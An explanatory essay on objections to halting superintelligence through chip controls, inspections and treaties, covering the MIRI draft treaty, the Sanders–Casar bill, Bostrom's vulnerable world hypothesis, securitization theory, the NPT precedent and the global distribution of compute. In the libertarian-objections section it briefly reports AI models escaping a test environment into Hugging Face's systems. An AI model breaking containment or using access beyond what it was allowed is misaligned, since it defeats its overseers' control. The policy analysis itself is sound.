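# Civil-liberties and Global South objections to halting superintelligence by security controls

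## Proposals to halt superintelligence and the three objections to them

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. One rule would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips together outside a monitored facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

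The rule would apply well beyond the few companies that build the strongest models. A medical school with twenty chips would have to move them to a site that inspectors regularly visit, or give some of them up. Supporters consider this a small burden for lowering the risk of human extinction. Opponents ask what else the inspectors would learn at those sites, and why a university in Lagos should need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a mid-sized model, as the draft would require if Nigeria signed it.

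A halt is a binding stop, for years or indefinitely, on developing AI beyond a set level. A securitized halt is one that governments enforce with national-security tools such as chip tracking, export controls, intelligence gathering and treaty enforcement. In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat to justify extraordinary measures, and critics think proposals for such a halt do this.

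### What the proposals would stop, and why

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (October 2025) contains a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Bills followed in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced one that Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls the first in the world. About two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the American bill faces long odds, and President Trump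 had told the UN General Assembly a day earlier that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

These texts define superintelligence differently. MIRI's researchers use the term for AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of an earlier version, Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These differences matter because the definition determines who faces the penalties.

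An automated training process builds a modern AI system by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system performs well, and nobody can yet read those weights well enough to say what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. Proponents of a halt infer that a system much more capable than people might pursue goals that nobody intended, and that people could not then correct it. The evidence for the size of this risk is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything, while the other 62 percent gave a lower chance. Scher and colleagues argue that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear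 industry. Some developers share the worry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of self-improving systems.

If a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, then it endangers everyone no matter who built it, and restraint by most countries protects nobody. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another developer did. These are rough guesses from late 2025 about reaching today's frontier, and they don't claim to know how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The halt therefore has to be global, and somebody has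 to be able to impose it on the unwilling. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in 2026 that countries in the agreement could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders. The premise that a single defector endangers everyone matters most for civil liberties, because without it ordinary domestic law would mostly be enough and much of the dispute over surveillance and sovereignty would disappear.

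### Why enforcement falls on chips

An AI system has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute, the processing power used to train and run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include several OpenAI employees, explains why regulators would choose to control compute. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips, however, are physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that draw as much power as a town, so outsiders can find them. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed.

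The supply chain makes this easier still. Sastry and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC held roughly 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, that Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics chips in data centers, and that the Dutch company ASML built all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC depends on. These figures are several years old, but Miotti describes the same bottleneck in 2026. He adds that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to track the construction of a large AI data center in the United Arab Emirates.

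Locating a data center is easier than learning what its computers are doing. Satellite images cannot show whether the machines inside are training a new model, running an old one or processing payroll. Finding that out would require the owners to monitor and report what their customers compute, as Sastry and colleagues concede, and this monitoring raises privacy concerns.

Most proposals measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, get a license for it, accept monitoring or give it up. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. MIRI's much stricter draft would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban new runs above 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model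 released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the level at which MIRI's draft would ban new runs.

The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. If one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, sixteen perform 1.6 × 10^16. Running continuously, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. An unmonitored cluster at the legal limit of 16 chips is therefore too slow to be practical for a forbidden run, but fast enough for a run that should have been reported. The authorities would have to learn of such a run in some other way.

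The thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If that continued, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. MIRI rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a single home computer would suffice after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting the research that produces better algorithms and checking compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, whom they number in the thousands or tens of thousands. This would avoid monitoring home computers by shifting part of the monitoring from machines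 to people. Sastry and colleagues had treated skilled people as a poor target for control, partly because privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit what governments may do to them.

### The three objections

The surveillance objection is that a securitized halt cannot work without new powers to find computers, identify their users and inspect what they run, and that governments would hold these powers over people not suspected of anything. Critics usually also predict function creep, in which a power granted for one purpose spreads to others. An agency that can see every large computation in order to find forbidden training can also see a newspaper's data analysis or a dissident group's translation software. The strength of the objection depends on how much the rules cover. Sastry and colleagues count about 140 data centers of the largest class worldwide in 2023, and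 rules confined to those would affect few people's private lives, while rules that start at 16 chips or cover researchers would affect many more.

Scher and colleagues admit that centralized AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and tracked researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They answer that, on the present course, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built. Signatories of the October 2025 statement similarly list threats to civil liberties among the dangers of superintelligence itself, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. This reply persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and soon. Anyone who expects it decades from now would be accepting definite harm from monitoring to prevent a speculative tyranny.

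The second objection is that a few powers would control compute. Whoever can cut off chips to enforce a halt can also cut them off for commercial or military reasons. Miotti presents it as an advantage that the supply chain is "controlled by Western countries and like-minded democracies", but a critic would see that control as the problem. MIRI's draft would add only China to this group, because its governing council starts with the United States and China and decides by their unanimous consent. There is some evidence that governments use this kind of power. Miotti also recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and that the company had to disable both. No halt was in force then, and he cites the episode because he finds the measure too weak, but it shows how quickly one government can cut off a service for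 users abroad.

A separate objection, often conflated with the one about concentrated control, is that a halt would exclude the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania (also called the "Global Majority"). Most of these countries would live under limits they had no part in setting. Scher and colleagues expect the two leading powers to draw in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions where offers fail. The limits would also preserve the leading companies' advantage, because the draft allows continued use of today's models. Companies that trained large systems before it took effect could go on selling them, while a newcomer in Jakarta or São Paulo could not train an equal. However, the draft would also stop American and Chinese companies from training bigger models,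 and if algorithms kept improving somewhat, a newcomer could do more within the same limit.

If Europe and Japan joined the governing council, power would be less concentrated, but most of Africa would be no better off. Giving poorer countries generous access to computing without changing the council would help them a great deal, but two governments could still withdraw that access.

### Who objects, and on what premise

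Some objectors doubt that superintelligence is dangerous, while others doubt only the use of security controls to halt it. Both can sign the same letter, but different things would change their minds.

AI-ethics critics, the scholars and groups who focus on present harms and corporate power, mostly doubt the danger, or at least doubt that it deserves priority. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, from autumn 2026, is a journalistic example. It argues that no company has built superintelligence and that the real threat is the spread of "non-autonomous systems falsely hailed as artificial intelligence" by firms that depend on surveillance. This argument is about which harms deserve attention and has little to do with chip inspections. It is also compatible with strong regulation, since the article blames decades of deregulation for the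 firms' power.

Digital-rights organizations, which defend privacy and free expression online, can object to monitoring powers without taking a view on superintelligence, though some are also skeptical of claims that AI could cause human extinction. If these powers invite abuse, they do so whether or not the threat used to justify them is real. A technical method of checking computations without revealing their content could in principle answer much of this objection.

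Scholars and governments of the Global South object on historical and distributive grounds. MIRI modeled the first article of its draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognized powers keep their weapons and everyone else forgoes them. A government can fully accept the danger of superintelligence and still refuse another such bargain or hold out for better terms. Other critics in this group think that talk of future superintelligence distracts from extraction already under way, which puts them closer to the AI-ethics critics.

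Libertarians and advocates of open-source AI (software that anyone may download, run and change) hold the most mixed views of the four groups. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) finds no technical, scientific or legal definition of superintelligence and calls the case for a ban "emotional speculation". He also expects China to ignore any agreement, so that a US ban would only weaken American defenses. Proponents of a ban share his worry about defectors but draw the opposite conclusion. They see OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as a warning of worse to come, while Raus sees it as a reason to enforce existing law and give defenders better tools.

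Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a narrower and stronger case, against the drafting of the American bill. Besides superintelligence, the bill would outlaw any system with a "precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, any one of which is enough, and the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The prohibition covers possessing or funding a system as well as building it. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would ban products already on the market. Criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Scripps News quotes Casar as saying "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and Congress could narrow the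 text to match that assurance. ControlAI says that its own draft bill would prohibit only superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. As introduced, though, the Sanders–Casar bill could send someone to prison over a system because of what a later one might do, which gives even people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous and don't fear surveillance a reason to object.

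## Before 2023: global surveillance, securitization and the nuclear precedent

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish people now for what a later AI system might do. The case for such preemptive control predates the bill, and its best-known version is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about dangerous inventions in general that mentions AI only in passing. Bostrom asked what a civilization would have to do to survive if some discovery made mass destruction easy, and part of his answer was to watch everyone all the time.

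### The urn and the panopticon

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks people have avoided a black one by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. For his main example, Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In that case, he argues, neither secrecy nor a ban on physics would have contained the knowledge for long. Governments would have confiscated glass and raided homes, and many cities would have burned anyway.

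Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

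He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong incentives to use a destructive capability | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
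| 2b | Very many people each profit from a slightly harmful act | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that responsible people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before first use |

Bostrom then considers four responses. He argues that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he sees sense in giving up especially dangerous lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium. A ban on superintelligence alone could fit that exception. He argues that changing people's motives would achieve little, because some weapons would need only one willing user. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily made weapons by 5 or 10 percent. The remaining two responses are extremely effective policing within states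 and strong governance among them.

To show what the policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse.

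He calculates that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP, but he doesn't claim that anyone could build the system at that price. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion. That is slightly more than 1 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, and less than 1 percent only after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. The expense would also be much harder for poor countries to bear, since $140 was more than half of annual output per person in Burundi.

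### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He holds that it gives a reason, in proportion to its probability, for stronger policing and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh this one, and he offers no overall verdict. He also lists dangers of stronger policing and governance, including despots whom nobody could overthrow, a population afraid to say anything unconventional and a world government in the hands of a bad ideology. For the near term he suggests narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biology labs.

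Some passages lean further toward surveillance than this neutrality suggests. Bostrom argues that a panopticon would take years to build but governments might have only days of warning, so they might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism" but thinks the risk might still be worth taking, partly because a careful project begun in calm times could preempt a worse one begun in a crisis. According to a box of policy implications at the top of the paper, a general defense against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The box does not mention that Bostrom reached no conclusion about whether such a system is desirable.

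Bostrom's remarks about sovereignty would worry a small country more than the surveillance necklace. If one malicious person could kill billions, he writes, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. Under his hypothesis, it would also be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else. Bostrom adds that people may want legitimate institutions for other reasons, but the argument itself does not give weaker countries a say.

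How much of this applies to superintelligence depends on which type of vulnerability it is. In an endnote, Bostrom classifies the race to build it as Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a less careful rival. He proposes the panopticon for weapons that are easy to make. For dangerous rivalry between states, he finds it "less clear how domestic surveillance could help", and he thinks stronger policing could just as well make the rivalry worse. Critics who treat the freedom tag as the natural result of a halt are therefore applying his remedy for a different danger. This defense of a halt holds only while building a superintelligence takes a state or a very large company. If better algorithms eventually let individuals build one, Bostrom's case for watching individuals would apply in full.

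### Objections from inside existential-risk studies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Bostrom's own field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), writing from his institute at Oxford and from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), criticized what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the beliefs that people should become something better than human, that the best future has the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future usually matter most. On this view, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction is.

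Cremer and Kemp argue that, under that definition, humanity must either build technologies so dangerous that they require universal surveillance or stop and suffer the catastrophe of stagnation. Without the definition, humanity could stop the dangerous technologies and keep the rest. In the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk*, they complain that scholars seldom ask how to do this and instead propose speeding up and slowing down different inventions with precise timing. So two of the earliest critics of securitizing existential risk favored taking bans and moratoria seriously.

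They say much less about enforcement. Their example of successful restraint is a 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed research. Governments gave up little by signing it, because the technique had never worked reliably, whereas advanced AI already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year. Anyone who wants to ban something that valuable has to explain how authorities would catch violators.

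Cremer and Kemp base their case against emergency powers on history. Kemp had made the same case in an earlier BBC article, which CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) summarized as a warning that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. The chapter cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11 and which broadly underpins the current US surveillance network. It also cites nuclear weapons, the closest precedent for a government response to an existential threat. Because war could come suddenly, the US president alone was given the power to launch them, and the same danger was used to justify military secrecy that may have done little to stop the bomb from spreading. Cremer and Kemp add that the groups best placed to run a surveillance system, such as militaries, very large technology firms and powerful states, are often the ones creating the hazards.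 MIRI's draft treaty would fit this pattern, since the two governments that would lead its council are home to the leading AI companies.

There is some statistical support for the worry that governments abuse emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic human rights suffer more after natural disasters where governments can declare a state of emergency more easily. Constitutions that give the executive more advantages in an emergency are also associated with more deaths, after controlling for the severity of the disaster. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. These are correlations, and the use of emergency powers after an earthquake is a poor guide to the effects of a treaty that legislatures debate and ratify over years. The findings bear more directly on what a president might do after an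 AI disaster with no treaty in place.

Cremer and Kemp are less fair to Bostrom when they call surveillance his "preferred solution", because he declined to say whether he preferred it. Their argument implies that intentions matter little. They don't accuse people who hold these ideas of wanting tyranny, but compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx's ideas. They propose putting plans for reducing existential risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens. This is meant to slow the adoption of emergency measures, but it would also slow a halt that its advocates consider urgent.

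### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Cremer and Kemp describe securitization as a way of talking that moves an issue out of normal politics and toward unelected military and intelligence officials. The theory comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) is the main text of the Copenhagen School. They treat security as something people do with words. A securitizing actor, such as a minister or a campaign group, declares that a "referent object", usually a state or a nation, faces a threat to its existence. The actor then claims the right to take extraordinary measures that break the normal rules, such as suspending rights or keeping decisions secret. Until the relevant audience accepts the claim, the actor has only made a "securitizing move".

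The October 2025 statement against superintelligence fits the early part of this scheme. Scientists and public figures are the actors, humanity is the referent object, and governments and voters are the audience. President Trump's speech at the UN shows that he, an indispensable member of that audience, has not accepted the claim. The measures fit less well. If a legislature debates a ban, passes it as ordinary law and leaves the courts free to review it, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would call the issue politicized rather than securitized, because nobody has broken the normal rules. Governments already license nuclear power stations this way. Secret lists of suspect researchers, or strikes on a foreign data center, would be full securitization.

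*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* also observes that securitization works best on behalf of mid-sized groups, especially nations, and that appeals on behalf of all humankind seldom succeed for long. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working, and an arms race followed. A defense ministry may likewise treat a warning that AI threatens everyone as a reason to build it before the enemy does, and the campaigners who gave the warning could not take it back.

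Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually prefer desecuritization, returning an issue to ordinary bargaining and debate. Treating something as a security matter silences opponents and strengthens whoever gets to define the threat, and they regard it as a failure to handle the issue through normal politics. They allow exceptions, such as an attack by an aggressor with whom nobody can negotiate. Their theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat and deliberately sets aside whether the threat is real. Calling a halt "securitized" therefore describes it and warns about its side effects, but leaves open whether it is justified. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd tries to supply a test for when securitization is justified. Her conditions include a real threat, something worth protecting, a proportionate response and an end to the measures once the threat has passed.

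Preferring normal politics also assumes that it is worth returning to. Claire Wilkinson made a related point in 2007, arguing from events in Kyrgyzstan that securitization theory contains European assumptions about state and society. For a country that buys all its advanced chips abroad, normal politics means depending on a few foreign companies and on foreign governments' export rules. Desecuritizing AI would protect the country's citizens from inspectors without giving its government any more influence.

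### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the most important case of a security regime with different rules for different countries. In 1965, the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which limits the category to the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

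Article I forbids those five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II all other members promise not to acquire them, and Article III requires these members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with consideration for developing regions. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The non-nuclear states' promise took effect at once and was subject to inspection, but the disarmament promise had no deadline or inspectorate.

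India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After its nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that if nuclear weapons gave the five powers security, nobody could explain why they would not do the same for India. Members had made the treaty permanent in 1995, which in his view turned a temporary inequality into a lasting one. His argument exposes a double standard but doesn't settle how to end it. India had long called for universal disarmament, then built an arsenal, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full inspections. Governments of the Global South can also think a two-tier treaty unjust and still want it. South Africa, which had lived under apartheid, had dismantled its own bombs, and its first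 democratic government helped to negotiate the 1995 extension. African states went on to declare their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

The disarmament record supports much of the complaint. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and unilateral cuts as the Cold War ended. No negotiation among all five powers has produced a disarmament treaty. Bostrom himself uses the nuclear case to show how badly states solve such problems. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both hold disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

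The treaty did better at stopping the spread of weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty recognizes five of the nine as nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Peaceful use of nuclear technology has been more modest than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seemed to promise. The IAEA has helped poorer members with radiotherapy and crop breeding, and it helped rid Zanzibar of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilized males. About thirty countries run nuclear power reactors, but Africa has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. Exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's restrictions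 on enrichment technology have annoyed developing countries ever since, because the treaty doesn't contain them. Anyone who offers poorer countries AI services in return for accepting limits inherits this history, in which donors withheld, with some reason, what recipients most wanted.

### Where chips resemble uranium

Chips resemble fissile material most in how they are supplied. Both are hard to make, both come from few suppliers, and a large project needs a lot of either. MIRI's draft also resembles the treaty in using a cutoff date, since companies could keep using models they had trained before the draft took effect.

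The comparison weakens when it comes to inspection. Few people have any use for highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA can monitor somewhat over a thousand sites without learning much about anyone's private life. The chips used to train AI also process medical records and newspaper archives. Uranium also leaves physical traces. In 2003 inspectors found enriched particles at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it before letting them take samples, whereas a finished training run leaves no residue on the chips. To verify how chips were used, inspectors would have to look at records of what customers did, unless verification methods that hide the content prove reliable.

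Even nuclear inspection grew more intrusive. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared locations. UN inspectors also worked in Iraq under a separate Security Council mandate, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used that mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. For anyone who fears function creep, this is better evidence than Bostrom's thought experiment, because the threat was real and a strong government reportedly used international inspectors' access for another purpose.

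Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but a data-center chip becomes outdated within several years, so whoever controls the supply can weaken a country by refusing replacements. An importing country would therefore be more dependent under a chip regime than under the nuclear one. Controls that work for bombs also fail for finished AI models, because anyone can copy a file. The equivalent of Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, which would restrict open-source developers who have never owned a large cluster.

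The objection that the Non-Proliferation Treaty creates two tiers of states applies only partly to a halt. The treaty lets five nuclear powers keep the weapons that everyone else gives up. Under a halt nobody would have a superintelligence, and the leading developers would have to stop at once, which is far more than Article VI requires of the nuclear powers. Those developers would still keep their existing models and most of the world's chips, and their governments would run the council. How serious that inequality is depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If it would escape whoever built it, as advocates of a halt believe, no government would gain by building one in secret, and the rest of the world would give up nothing that powerful states keep. If someone could control it, the governments overseeing the inspections would have the strongest motive and the best opportunity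 to cheat. India and Brazil would then have at least as much reason to distrust the halt as India had to distrust the treaty.

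## 2019 to 2026: data colonialism and the unequal distribution of compute

India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty over which states may hold a weapon. Since about 2019, scholars of technology have developed a different complaint, that the companies building AI repeat some of what colonial powers did. These scholars wrote first about data and took up chips several years later. Some of the claims that critics can now make against a halt therefore come from work on another problem.

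### Data as something taken

The term "data colonialism" comes from Nick Couldry, a media sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York. Their article *Data Colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) reached print in 2019. They point out that, unlike the oil to which data are often compared, a record of someone's day exists only if somebody has arranged to capture it. They call these arrangements data relations. When a person uses a map, a fitness band or a workplace login, the terms of use turn what she does into records that a company controls. They argue that companies treat daily life as free for the taking, as colonizers treated land. *Data Colonialism* predicts a social order built on continuous tracking, with new opportunities to discriminate against people and steer their behavior.

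In a later definition, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), Couldry and Mejias describe data colonialism as "an emerging social order" for appropriating human life through digital data. They mean colonialism literally. An obvious objection is that accepting an app's terms of service involves none of the conquest, slavery and mass killing of colonial rule. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they concede that the modes, intensity, scale and context of dispossession have changed, but argue that the drive to acquire "territory" from which capital can extract value has stayed the same.

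The breadth of this theory complicates its use on behalf of poorer countries. Couldry and Mejias argue that the appropriation works wherever people or things are attached to digital networks, so it affects a commuter in London as well as a trader in Lagos. They ask readers to understand big data from the Global South because colonial history makes the pattern easier to recognize there. But they describe a wrong that companies do to nearly everybody, and they propose a new legal and regulatory order as the remedy.

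*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses colonial history to analyze AI. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build general-purpose AI, and Marie-Therese Png was at Oxford. The paper's central idea is coloniality, the patterns of power that outlive colonial rule. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, intending to use them in Britain and the United States. Another is the hiring of low-paid workers in poorer countries to label the data that AI systems learn from.

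"Decolonial AI" (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) recommends three tactics. Engineers should question the assumptions behind a system while they build it, which the paper calls a critical technical practice. Institutions in rich countries should learn from the people they usually set out to teach. The people whom AI affects should renew the communities through which they can act politically. These tactics would change who shapes AI and how, without requiring anyone to stop building it.

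Png's *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) moved the argument to governance. She contrasts the "Inclusive AI Governance" discourse led by Northern institutions with the concerns of critical and decolonial writers from the Global South, which include monopolies over infrastructure and regulation, commercial exploitation, and harm to the people who mine the materials and do the labor behind AI. She gives Southern actors three roles: challenging processes that exclude them, explaining how risks appear in their own societies, and supplying alternative ways of governing. Her concern with infrastructure monopolies leads directly to compute, although in 2022 nobody had yet counted which countries had any.

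### Which countries host AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first count of where cloud companies rent out AI chips. In October 2023, they used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centers usually named after a nearby city. They noted which Nvidia AI chips customers could rent in each region. The most important chips were the H100 from 2023, the A100 from 2020 and the V100 from 2017. The researchers also interviewed ten experts from government, research and the cloud companies.

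They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and AI chips in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22, almost as many as the rest of the world together. Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted the world into three groups:

- The Compute North is the 17 countries that hosted A100s or H100s, which are suited to training AI models. Apart from China and India, all of them belong to what people usually call the Global North.
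- The Compute South is the 13 countries that hosted only V100s, which are too slow for training large models but good enough for running finished ones. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.
- The Compute Desert is everywhere else, including nine countries with cloud regions that offered no AI chips at all.

The names describe where the machines are and nothing more. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, falls into the Compute South because its one cloud region offered only V100s. The United Arab Emirates, with its large new AI data center, was still in the Desert in October 2023. Rich countries can buy their way out. Poorer ones mostly cannot, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues place every low-income and lower-middle-income country in the Desert, following the International Monetary Fund's classification. (The World Bank's would make India an exception.)

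Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted regions because a state can most easily enforce its laws on things inside its borders. A Compute North government could demand an audit before anyone trains a model on its territory. A Compute South government could at least decide which systems run locally, while a poor country in the Compute Desert could do neither. Citing Png, Lehdonvirta and colleagues treat compute governance as a possible source of power for states with neither a leading AI company nor a large market. They object to how that power is distributed, because few of the states that need it have any chips to govern.

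The census shows which types of chip a region offers but not how many, and the cloud companies would not disclose the numbers. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. The experts generally expected American regions to have more chips of any given type, so the real inequality is probably larger than the census shows.

US export controls explain why China had no H100s to rent, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the controls cannot explain why most other countries hosted older chips too. One possible reason is that new chips reach nearby markets first. Another is economies of scale. Few customers train large models, and they can send the work to an American data center at little cost, so a cloud company gains by putting its best machines in a few places. Applications such as voice assistants need a server close to the user, which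 would explain why the older chips spread more widely. If scale is the main reason, chips would stay concentrated even without a treaty to halt superintelligence.

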